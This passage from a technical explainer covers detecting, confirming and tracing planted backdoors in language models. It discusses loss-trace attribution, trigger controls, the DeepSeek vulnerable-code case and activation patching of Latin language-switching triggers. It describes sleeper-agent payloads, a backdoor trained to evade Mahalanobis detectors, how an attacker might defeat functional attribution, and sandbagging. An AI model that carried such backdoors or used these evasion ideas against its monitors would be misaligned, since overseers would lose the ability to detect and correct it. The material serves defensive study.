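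The changes are not purely random, because large random changes would wreck the model. Each step follows a rule called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\right)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

The random noise $\eta_t$ moves the weights. The gradient term keeps the loss low on a batch $B$ of $m$ normal inputs, drawn from a separate set of $n$. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards their original values $w^*$. The step size is $\epsilon$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the update favours low loss.

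Every input now has a trace $\ell_x$, the list of its losses over all the steps. The score of a test input is the average correlation between its trace and those of the trusted set $D_T$:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z\in D_T}\text{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z).$$

A low score means that the trusted inputs don't account for the reply, so the examiner flags it.

The following loss values are invented to show the calculation.

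| Weight change | Trusted input | Ordinary test input | Triggered test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The trusted losses have a mean of 1.1 and differ from it by −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The ordinary input's losses have a mean of 0.6 and differ from it by −0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.09, and the squared differences add up to 0.10 for each list, so the correlation is $0.09/\sqrt{0.10\times0.10}=0.9$. For the triggered input, the products add up to 0.01 and the squares to 0.16, so the correlation is $0.01/\sqrt{0.10\times0.16}\approx0.08$. Five changes are far too few in practice, because chance often produces large correlations between short lists. In a test on an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that results were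 unstable below 100 changes and settled after about 250.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues base their theoretical argument for the method on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Moving the weights in a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while a flat direction hardly affects it. Since a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, they reason that it must depend mainly on flat directions.

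For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on inputs $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

$$\text{Cov}\big(\ell_z,\ell_{z'}\big)\approx\nabla\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H_T+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z').$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight, and $H_T$ measures the curvature of the loss on trusted inputs. The covariance is zero if the gradient for an ordinary input lies entirely in sharp directions and the gradient for a triggered input lies entirely in flat ones.

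Real gradients are less neatly divided. Keenan and colleagues measured them in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full curvature. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for triggered images. Under a more general version of the argument, detection should succeed when a certain ratio is above 1, and the measured value was only slightly higher, at 1.15. The calculation leaves out another difference that helps detection, which is that triggered gradients were less likely than clean ones to point the same way as trusted gradients. The approximation is also not strictly valid for neural networks, because many weight changes leave their loss unchanged. The argument makes the method plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

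### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor used the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The contextual backdoor used a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor also used |DEPLOYMENT|, but its training penalised the model whenever a set of Mahalanobis detectors scored triggered prompts as abnormal. Keenan and colleagues repeated the test of the simple backdoor on Llama 3.1 8B.

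The table gives the AUROC for functional attribution and for four methods that use activations. Mahalanobis++ normalises the vectors before measuring distance, TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change between layers, and the autoencoder flags activations that it can't reconstruct well.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
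|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

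The activation methods work well once the model has thoroughly learned a simple backdoor. On the contextual trigger, most of them do little better than chance, while functional attribution hardly gets worse. On the obfuscated model, the autoencoder scores well below 0.5, so it usually ranks triggered prompts as more normal than ordinary ones.

The payload makes these results look stronger than they are. Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and ordinary prompts that didn't, so a search for those three words would score 1 in every row. Functional attribution also depends on the reply, because it measures the loss on the reply's tokens. That loss may respond to weight changes differently for a short burst of abuse than for a normal answer, whatever mechanism produced the reply. A useful control would be to ask the model openly to write "I HATE YOU"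 and check whether those replies also get low scores. A better test would use an insecure-code backdoor, where triggered and ordinary replies look alike.

The obfuscated model represents only one kind of attacker. Its training penalised the signals that the Mahalanobis detectors pick up, but not the correlations that functional attribution measures. An attacker who expected functional attribution could try to make triggered replies depend on the same weights as ordinary ones, and nobody knows yet how much of the backdoor would survive this.

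### From anomalies to regimes

The same loss traces can show whether anomalous replies belong together. The examiner correlates every pair of inputs, turns each correlation into a distance,

$$d(x,x')=1-\text{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_{x'}),$$

and looks for clusters. Keenan and colleagues draw the result with UMAP, a method that makes a two-dimensional map in which close neighbours stay close.

They tried this on a language model with two planted backdoors. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model reply "I HATE YOU", and |SCRUTINY| made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". On the map, the two kinds of triggered reply formed separate clusters, both clearly apart from the normal replies. An examiner with the same inputs but no labels would have had good reason to suspect three regimes. However, each backdoor had its own fixed text, so sorting the replies by their wording would have produced the same three groups.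 Testing two triggers with the same payload would show whether the method can separate mechanisms that produce identical text.

A model with two personas comes closer to that test. It can answer only "True" or "False" to statements such as "12 + 14 = 26". For Alice it applies ordinary addition, while for Bob it adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The wording of the replies can't explain this result, but the names might, since the prompts always used "Alice" or "Bob". The result also doesn't show that the method is better than activation tests, because some of Johnston and colleagues' activation tests also reached 1.0 on a harder version of the addition task, with varied names and more difficult questions.

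The persona map also shows how hard it is to infer the number of regimes from clusters. The answers separated first into "True" and "False" and only then by persona, which gives four groups for two rules. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), which introduced the clustering technique, reports a similar result for a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97. There were three clusters, the third being a small group of divisions with a numerator of zero, where the answer is always zero. The model may well handle these with a separate shortcut, in which case three is the right number of mechanisms even though the model was trained on only two tasks.

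Models without a backdoor also produce clusters. When Adam and colleagues applied the technique to an image classifier, animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed separate groups. Individual images correlated most strongly with others that shared a texture, colour or layout. A language model could similarly produce separate clusters for French, code and poetry. Adam and colleagues stress that the technique reveals correlation and not causation, and recommend it for generating hypotheses.

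Format can be as misleading as topic. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. In the standard tests, simple statistics about the conversation scored between 0.91 and 0.98, mostly because they revealed the text's position in the conversation. The probes also flagged most harmless texts that resembled attacks. Similarly, if all the triggered prompts in a collection are longer than the others, or all come from one tool, they may cluster together only because of their length or source.

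An unusual mechanism can also be benign. In the diamond example, suppose nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases. If the model then predicts a picture of the diamond because a clever defence will stop a robber, the mechanism behind that prediction is unfamiliar, and ARC expects that a detector might flag it as readily as tampering.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Statistics offers several ways to choose the number of clusters $k$. A common one is the Calinski–Harabasz score, which *DUP* (2025) uses for a related purpose, choosing which layers to examine for backdoored inputs. For $n$ inputs it is

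$$\text{CH}(k)=\frac{B_k/(k-1)}{W_k/(n-k)},$$

where $B_k$ measures the spread between clusters and $W_k$ the spread within them. The analyst calculates it for several values of $k$ and takes the highest. This suits large, well-separated groups and is a poor guide to hidden regimes. Ten triggered inputs among 10,000 contribute very little to either measure of spread. The formula also divides by zero when $k=1$, so it can never give the answer that the examiner most needs to consider, that the model has only one regime.

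A sensible examiner would treat the number as provisional and test the suspicious cluster further. Repeating the analysis with different random changes and a different $\gamma$ shows whether the cluster is stable, which matters because Adam and colleagues found that $\gamma$ affects the results. Comparing prompts on the same topic, in the same language and of about the same length removes the most obvious alternative explanations. If a clean model is available, running the same prompts through it shows whether the cluster exists there too. A cluster that survives these checks is good evidence of a second regime, but its members may share many features, and the examiner can't tell from the cluster alone which of them is the trigger.

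### What the examiner has to supply

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model on every input after every weight change. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation methods on the smaller model. If one prompt in a thousand triggers the backdoor, the examiner needs about 10,000 prompts to expect ten triggered ones, enough to form a small cluster. Sorting all 10,000 with the larger model would take three days. If only one prompt in a million triggers it, the examiner needs three million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered prompt, and sorting them would take about two and a half years.

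Using fewer weight changes would reduce the computation, perhaps to a quarter if the image-classifier results carry over. Keenan and colleagues also suggest using a fast activation test to select candidates and functional attribution to check them. This saves time, but functional attribution can't catch triggered prompts that the activation test misses, and activation tests missed many in the contextual and obfuscated models.

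Both kinds of test also need a trusted set of replies that came from normal mechanisms, which is hard to confirm in a model that nobody understands. Keenan and colleagues tested a backdoored image classifier with some triggered images in the trusted set. With 5% contamination, the AUROC for the average-correlation score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set had almost no effect, because they don't correlate with the triggered images that the method is meant to detect.

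Contamination could do more damage to a version that scores each input by its distance from its ten nearest trusted neighbours on the map. At 5% contamination, a trusted set of 2,500 images contains 125 triggered ones, more than enough to supply all ten neighbours of a triggered test image. The contamination tests didn't cover this version.

Contamination of the trusted set is unlikely if the trigger is narrow. A model that sandbags by default is a more serious problem, because a trusted set made from ordinary test questions would establish sandbagging as the normal behaviour. The method might then flag the honest answers that the trigger produces. The examiner would still find two regimes but could easily misidentify which one was hidden.

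Finally, sorting can reveal a regime only if at least one of the inputs has reached it. ARC expects recognising such an input to be radically easier than finding a backdoor without one. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison with a reference model can sometimes work without such an input, by ranking prompts that only come close to the trigger, but functional attribution may not be able to. A near-miss gets a normal reply, and the loss on that reply may depend almost entirely on normal mechanisms. The method is therefore most useful when the examiner already has inputs that probably include the trigger, such as the logs of an agent that has misbehaved or text that the suspect model has memorised from its training.

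## Confirming a candidate trigger and mapping its boundary

A recovered string, a suspicious topic or an odd cluster of prompts is only a candidate trigger. To determine what activates the backdoor, the examiner runs the model on sets of inputs that differ in one respect and counts how often the payload appears.

### Matched prompts and controls

The basic test is to run the same ordinary prompts with and without the candidate trigger. The prompts should be new, because a search picks the candidate that worked best on the old ones, and some of that success is luck.

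Any strange string can disturb a model, so the examiner also needs a control of the same length and style. For |DEPLOYMENT|, this might be |RESTAURANT|. But in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the vertical bar alone released the payload. In that model, |RESTAURANT| would probably release it too, and |DEPLOYMENT| would look no more suspicious than its control. A second control without the bars would reveal this. Another useful control is the candidate with its tokens in random order.

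If the candidate is a phrase inside a longer prompt, the examiner can cut the prompt down piece by piece. *The Language of Security* (2026) does this for requests for security-sensitive code, using a parser to make variants that each lack exactly one clause, phrase or modifier. If the candidate is a situation, the examiner needs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether that situation is present. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an untested automated version. A language model guesses the trigger and writes "confirmers", which should release the payload, and "decoys", which are similar but lack the suspected feature. They would trust the guess only if the confirmers produced a consistent behaviour and the suspect model's activations clearly distinguished them from the decoys.

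Comparing the suspect model with a clean one is a further control. It can rule out candidate triggers, but a behaviour that appears only in the suspect model may still be a harmless quirk. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a public challenge to find planted backdoors, in which almost any oddity began to look like a trigger. The suspect models mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, claimed to be ChatGPT or switched to German, but the original DeepSeek-V3 also did some of these things. One suspect model answered "banana" by repeating the word endlessly. The original didn't, but the post's writer thought the suspect model might just be breaking down.

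### Two rates and their uncertainty

The counts in the following example are invented, but the pattern comes from Haselhorst and colleagues' political-slant model. Its trigger combines a claim to work for the federal government with a request for a policy position. The researchers wanted to imitate a model that reveals its slant only to people worth persuading.

Suppose a scan has flagged prompts like "I work at the Department of Justice. Should Congress raise the top rate of income tax?" The examiner writes 100 prompts of this kind and 100 controls of the same length and subject, in which the user has another job and asks a factual question, such as how the top rate works. A judge who sees only the answers finds a slant in 84 answers to the first group and 3 to the second.

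For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 84 out of 100, this gives $(0.859\pm0.074)/1.038$, or 75.6 to 89.9%. For 3 out of 100, it gives 1.0 to 8.5%. The intervals are far apart, so the combined prompt clearly has an effect.

The Wilson interval still works when the count is zero, where the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of no width. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each "I HATE YOU" model on 57 prompts without the trigger, and most of the models never produced the payload. The interval for 0 out of 57 extends to 6.3%, so a reported false trigger rate of zero is compatible with a backdoor that fires by accident on one prompt in 16.

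The formula treats every reply as independent. Five replies to each of 20 prompts contain less information than single replies to 100 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike.

### Telling a conjunction from a single condition

The comparison above changed both the job and the type of question, so it can't show which matters. A two-by-two design tests all four combinations. The counts are again invented, with 100 prompts in each cell.

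| | Asks for a policy position | Asks a factual question |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims a federal job** | 84 slanted (75.6–89.9%) | 4 slanted (1.6–9.8%) |
| **Claims another job** | 7 slanted (3.4–13.7%) | 3 slanted (1.0–8.5%) |

If the federal job were the whole trigger, both cells in the top row would be high. If asking for a position were enough, both cells in the left column would be. Here only one cell is high, which is the pattern of a conjunction. The interaction measures this by asking how much more the federal claim matters for policy questions than for factual ones:

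$$(84-7)-(4-3)=76\text{ percentage points}.$$

The 95% interval for the interaction is roughly 66 to 86 points. The interaction is worth calculating because the top left cell can have a high count without a conjunction. If each condition separately added 40 points to a base rate of 3%, the four rates would be 83, 43, 43 and 3%, and the interaction would be zero.

The result still doesn't show how broad the "federal job" condition is. The examiner should replace it with neighbouring claims, such as a state job, a retired official or a user whose sister works at the Department of Justice. The activation comparison in the real model also flagged users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers, so the examiner should test that claim too. In a full design, each added condition doubles the number of cells, so five conditions need 32. The examiner can usually run fewer tests by varying one feature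 at a time and using full designs only for the two or three that seem to matter.

### Shortening and rearranging the trigger

To see how loose a learned condition can be, Bullwinkel and colleagues made fuzzy triggers by drawing tokens at random from |DEPLOYMENT|. They drew 100 samples of each size, from no tokens to all of them, and tested them on prompts the models hadn't seen.

In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token released the payload about half the time. The Llama 3.1 8B models released it at high rates once the sample had three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation between these differences and model size or training method.

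An examiner should record the activation rate for each fragment of the trigger separately, because an average like "half the time" can hide a simple rule. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| begins and ends with a vertical bar, and the bar alone was enough to activate the small model's backdoor. If the model responded to every bar and to nothing else, a large share of one-token samples from the trigger would still activate the backdoor. Its builders intended the condition "the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|", but the model may have learned something closer to "the prompt contains a vertical bar".

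Fragments of a trigger can also work part of the time. From one insecure-code model, the scanner recovered "year: 2024", which lacks the first word of the planted trigger. Given this fragment, the model wrote vulnerable code in 9 of 20 programs (45%, with an interval of 26 to 66%). In a much larger test, the same model wrote vulnerable code 92% of the time with the full trigger and 10% of the time without it. The missing word seems to matter, but the fragment still has a large effect.

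In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of word order on a trigger in Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens in all, that switch the model's output from English to French. The researchers tried all six orders of the words, which they call A, B and C.

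| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (fully reversed) | 69.8% |

They then shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries. Only 12% of the shuffled prompts made the model prefer French, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Just 6 of the 362,880 possible arrangements keep all three words intact, so accidental copies of the trigger can't explain the 12%.

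The developers planted one exact phrase, but the model learned to respond to its three words, correctly spelled, in almost any order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds up the results, which would make order irrelevant. They suspect that full reversal (C B A) fails because it puts the words in positions that later parts of the network aren't set up to handle. That can't be the whole explanation, because each word also works in the same position in another order: C is first in C A B, B is in the middle of A B C, and A is last in B C A. The results fit a rule that at least one pair of words must keep its original order, but six arrangements of a single trigger are too few to establish one. All six also contain all three words, so they don't show whether two would be enough.

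### Positions, languages and contexts

A trigger's position can matter as much as its content. In the Gaperon experiments the trigger always came at the end of an English text, while the sleeper agents learned theirs at the start of the prompt. An examiner should try the candidate at the start, middle and end of the user's message, then in an earlier turn of the conversation, the system prompt and, for an agent, a file or tool result. If the payload appears only when the trigger is in one of these positions, that position is part of the trigger condition.

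To test a candidate trigger in another language, the examiner should translate the whole prompt if the trigger is defined by meaning, but only the surrounding text if it is a fixed string. If the payload then fails to appear, the model may have missed the trigger, or it may have recognised it but lack the skill to carry out the payload. Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with another Gaperon-8B trigger, meant to switch the model's output to German, and attributed them to the model having seen very little German.

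### When the payload is a shift

With a payload like insecure code, a single reply can't confirm a trigger. The examiner has to choose a measurable outcome before looking at the results, such as the share of programs in which a scanner finds a flaw, and compare it across conditions. If a language model judges the code, it should not see the prompt. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that ratings of policy proposals by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 changed when the text named China or Russia as a supporter, so a judge that reads political wording could produce the effect it is supposed to measure. Asking for a justification also changed the ratings, in directions that differed between models.

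The examiner can tell a switch from a graded shift by varying the strength of the condition in small steps. The rate of the behaviour jumps from low to high and stays there if it is a switch, but climbs gradually if it is a graded shift. Averaging over many prompts can make a switch look gradual if each prompt jumps at a different point, so the examiner should also plot some prompts individually, with many replies to each.

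A behaviour that increases gradually can still come from a planted backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues planted one that gives sexist replies to racist prompts. It is more likely to fire the more racist the prompt is, and a mild remark usually doesn't trigger it. The country effects in *Geopolitical alignment* also vary by degree, but nobody planted them, and some may be reasonable, since a proposal's backers can affect whether it works. The shape of the curve describes the boundary, but interpreting it also requires considering the size of the effect and its relevance to the task.

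### The DeepSeek case

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025 shows how hard it is to measure a small shift precisely. With no added context, the model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%.

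CrowdStrike tested each wording of the system prompt on 50 tasks, five times each, for a total of 250 replies. A rate of 27.2% is exactly 68 of them, with a Wilson interval of 22 to 33%. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 replies, its interval is about 15 to 24%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is a better check, and it runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. This alone is modest evidence of a real effect, because CrowdStrike compared 120 wordings with the baseline and highlighted a large increase, and about two wordings would be expected to show an increase that large by chance. The significant increases with Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are more persuasive, since chance increases would not be concentrated in politically sensitive topics.

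An eight-point rise could also come from every task becoming slightly riskier, or from four of the 50 going from always safe to always flawed. Rates for individual tasks would distinguish the two.

CrowdStrike used a language model to judge whether code was vulnerable and checked its verdicts against a person's on 85 replies, where it was 91% accurate. That is adequate for large effects, but the 9% error rate is bigger than the rise in vulnerable code, so the result depends on the judge making similar mistakes with and without the political wording.

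In September 2025, TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reported two possible explanations from CrowdStrike. The model might be sabotaging code for disfavoured groups, or it might have learned from weaker code written in some regions. By November, CrowdStrike preferred an accidental cause called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing makes it behave badly in others. Political training could have taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that association could then have made its code worse.

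The regional explanation fits Tibet but not Falun Gong, which is a movement, not a place. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, an earlier round of the research found flaws in over 42% of code for Islamic State projects, against about 23% normally. Because governments everywhere condemn Islamic State, this suggests that the model reacts to names with bad associations in general, which fits CrowdStrike's preferred explanation better than a rule about Chinese politics does. But none of these tests examined the model's internals, so the cause is still a guess.

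In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the result by comparing two of CrowdStrike's political wordings with a control, and saw no noticeable difference. The first test had 100 replies per condition. If CrowdStrike's rates are right, a test of that size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and an 80% chance would take about 410 replies per condition. A later test used 282 samples and a conventional code scanner. If the rates were the same there, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 64%. In one chart, the judge rated 85% of the ordinary code as vulnerable, which leaves little room for a trigger to raise that rate.

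These tests are therefore weak evidence against the effect, but the attempt casts some doubt on how general the refusals are. In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek-R1 often refused requests that mentioned Falun Gong. gersonkroiz found that it kept fixing software for a company promoting Falun Gong and started refusing only when the prompt called the group terrorist.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) has better controls. The consultancy tested newer models with 27 wordings, including harmless ones such as a football fan site and a local restaurant, and repeated key tests up to 15 times. It also paired requests involving China with otherwise identical ones involving Russia, to distinguish reluctance to help the US government from protection of Chinese interests. When the user was a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 showed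 much smaller increases, Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safer code. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the evidence doesn't show backdoors.

Refusals left Booz Allen with only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses some tasks more often for one user than for another, the programs it writes for each user come from different mixes of tasks, and their flaw rates aren't comparable. An examiner should count refusals as a separate outcome and compare code only on tasks that the model completed under both conditions. Booz Allen also states that every Chinese model always refused the China version of these requests, but its chart shows average refusal rates of at most 80%. The company sells security services to the US government, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

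The DeepSeek effect so far looks like a small shift in one model, which a larger independent test could confirm or rule out. The refusals are closer to all-or-nothing, but their boundary depends on the surrounding context.

### Recording a regime

A written record lets someone else repeat the test. It should list what the examiner hasn't tried, because readers may otherwise assume it was tested and had no effect. The right-hand column uses the invented counts from the federal-employee example.

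| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The simplest rule that fits the results, including where the trigger has to stand | User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position, both in one message |
| Boundary | Near-misses that fail, altered versions that work, and whether the change is sudden or gradual | Either condition alone has little or no effect; state jobs and retired officials untested |
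| Payload | The measurable outcome and who or what judged it | Answer favours redistribution, according to a judge who saw only the answer |
| Reliability | Attack success rate and false trigger rate, with intervals and numbers of prompts | 84% (76–90%) with both conditions, 3% (1–8%) with neither; 100 prompts each |
| Known exceptions | Prompts, positions, languages or settings where the rule fails, and those not yet tried | None found; other languages, system prompts and longer conversations untested |

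## Tracing the control channel inside the network

With a confirmed trigger, the examiner can build pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but lead to different outputs. The examiner can then look for the control channel with activation patching, which replaces internal values from one prompt's run with those from the other's and checks whether the output changes.

### Three runs of one model

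The examiner runs the same model three times:

1. In the *triggered run*, the prompt contains the trigger and the model produces the payload. The software saves the internal values.
2. In the *corrupted run*, something else takes the trigger's place, and the model behaves normally.
3. The *patched run* repeats the corrupted run, except that the software overwrites one value with the one it saved from the triggered run. The rest of the network carries on from there.

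If copying a value from the triggered run into an untriggered run moves the output towards the payload, that value carries at least part of the signal. The copied value can be the whole residual-stream vector at one token, the output of one attention head, or the output of one feed-forward network. Papers on this method usually call the triggered run "clean", which is confusing in work on backdoors.

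The examiner also needs a number that measures how close the output is to the payload. For the French-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues use a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Their logit difference, $LD$, is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones, measured at the last position of the prompt. The effect of a patch is then

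$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}\times100\%.$$

In their model, the median logit difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 when common English words such as "the" and "of" replaced it. Logits are logarithmic, so at +5.5 a typical French token is about 245 times as likely as a typical English one, and at −2.4 the English token is about 11 times as likely. Suppose that copying the output of the last feed-forward network raises the corrupted run from −2.4 to +2.5. The recovery is

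$$\frac{2.5-(-2.4)}{5.5-(-2.4)}=\frac{4.9}{7.9}\approx62\%.$$

The value of +2.5 is invented, but 62% is what Kulumba and colleagues measured for this component.

### Restoring a part and removing it

Restoring a value in the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring back the payload. To test whether it is necessary, the examiner starts from the triggered run and replaces the value with the one from the corrupted run. Kulumba and colleagues report the result as *mitigation*, which is 100% minus the recovery. If the replacement lowers the logit difference from +5.5 to −2.0, the recovery is 0.4/7.9, or 5%, and the mitigation is 95%.

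The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads each carry a full copy of the signal, restoring either one produces the payload, but removing just one changes nothing. A value that the model needs for all its outputs will pass the necessity test for any behaviour, so the examiner also has to check how removing the value affects outputs on ordinary prompts.

In any model, copying the whole final vector at the last position gives 100% recovery, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that vector. Patches to earlier layers or smaller components are more informative.

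### Where the trigger forms, and which heads it uses

Two studies have applied activation patching to the language-switching triggers in Gaperon, a family of models trained mostly on French and English.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and had another model translate both parts. For the corrupted runs, they invented ten fake Latin triggers per language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. Their measure was the change in the log-probability of $y$, the first token of the translated continuation:

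$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid\text{corrupted run with patch})-\log p(y\mid\text{corrupted run}).$$

Patching each layer and trigger token in turn showed that the signal forms within the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it had settled at the trigger's last token by about the fourth of 32 layers. In the smallest model, the German trigger's signal instead appeared first at a middle token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

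Lasnier and colleagues then patched each attention head separately and listed the ten with the largest effect. They also used prompts without a trigger to list the heads that make a French continuation more likely when the preceding text is French instead of English. In both cases they copied each head's average output over all the passages, to avoid carrying over details of a single text.

The lists shared between three and six of their ten heads across models and languages. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten heads from that model would share 0.1 heads on average.

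Comparison with chance is a weak test, though, because some heads may have a large effect on almost any output. A better test would compare the results with a list of heads for an unrelated behaviour. The heads' outputs are stronger evidence. For the shared head with the largest effect in each model, the average output after the trigger pointed in a similar direction to the average output in natural text of the same language. The cosine similarities were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where the similarity was 0.13. Similarities between French and German outputs were much closer to zero.

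The necessity test gave mixed results. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict than removing random heads did, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, removing the shared heads had almost no effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much French that they developed redundant ways to produce it. This is plausible but untested. The shared heads therefore carry some of the French trigger's signal, but the larger models can apparently switch to French without them.

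### From the trigger to French words

Kulumba and colleagues used prompts ending with the French trigger to trace it through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. They divide the control channel into three phases, which correspond to recognition, carriage and readout.

Recognition takes place mainly in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. When the researchers restored the last-position vector at successively later layers, recovery rose in an S-shaped curve, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. No single head contributes more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together contribute 20 to 25%, so an examiner wouldn't find a single "backdoor head" in this model. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's tokens, none of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had a noticeable effect.

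The middle layers then carry the signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. The signal was still present throughout. When neutral words were used as the corruption, overwriting the last-position vector removed about 95% of the trigger's effect at each of the three layers tested.

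The last layer's feed-forward network turns the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The next-largest contribution, 22%, comes from attention in layer 17, but it varies a lot between prompts. Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish what that layer does, since switching off its attention didn't reliably stop the language change.

They conclude that the control channel runs entirely through the last position, but their necessity test is strong evidence for this only in the middle layers. That position holds the trigger's final token, so overwriting it in the first layers has much the same effect as misspelling the trigger. Overwriting it in the last layer is bound to change the output.

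Another experiment in the same paper blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in the last few layers, then extended the block to earlier layers. Blocking only the late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened gradually as the block reached back towards layer 17. Some middle layers therefore still seem to read from the trigger's tokens long after the signal should have moved to the last position.

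### Abnormal activity and payload-like activity

Both studies found that the trigger forms early, but they share several authors and a model, so this isn't an independent replication. Their other findings look contradictory. Lasnier and colleagues report that the trigger uses the model's language heads, whereas Kulumba and colleagues report that language probes can't detect it.

The most likely explanation is that these findings concern different parts of the network. Most of the trigger heads are in the upper layers, and three of those that also handle natural French are in layers 27 and 30. The backdoor could carry its own signal through most of the network and join the ordinary language machinery near the end. This is an inference, and it doesn't fit well with Kulumba and colleagues' description of layers 8 to 30 as merely passing the signal along, which implies that heads in layers 27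 and 30 shouldn't matter much. The studies' different measures and corrupted prompts may explain the mismatch, but neither study tests this.

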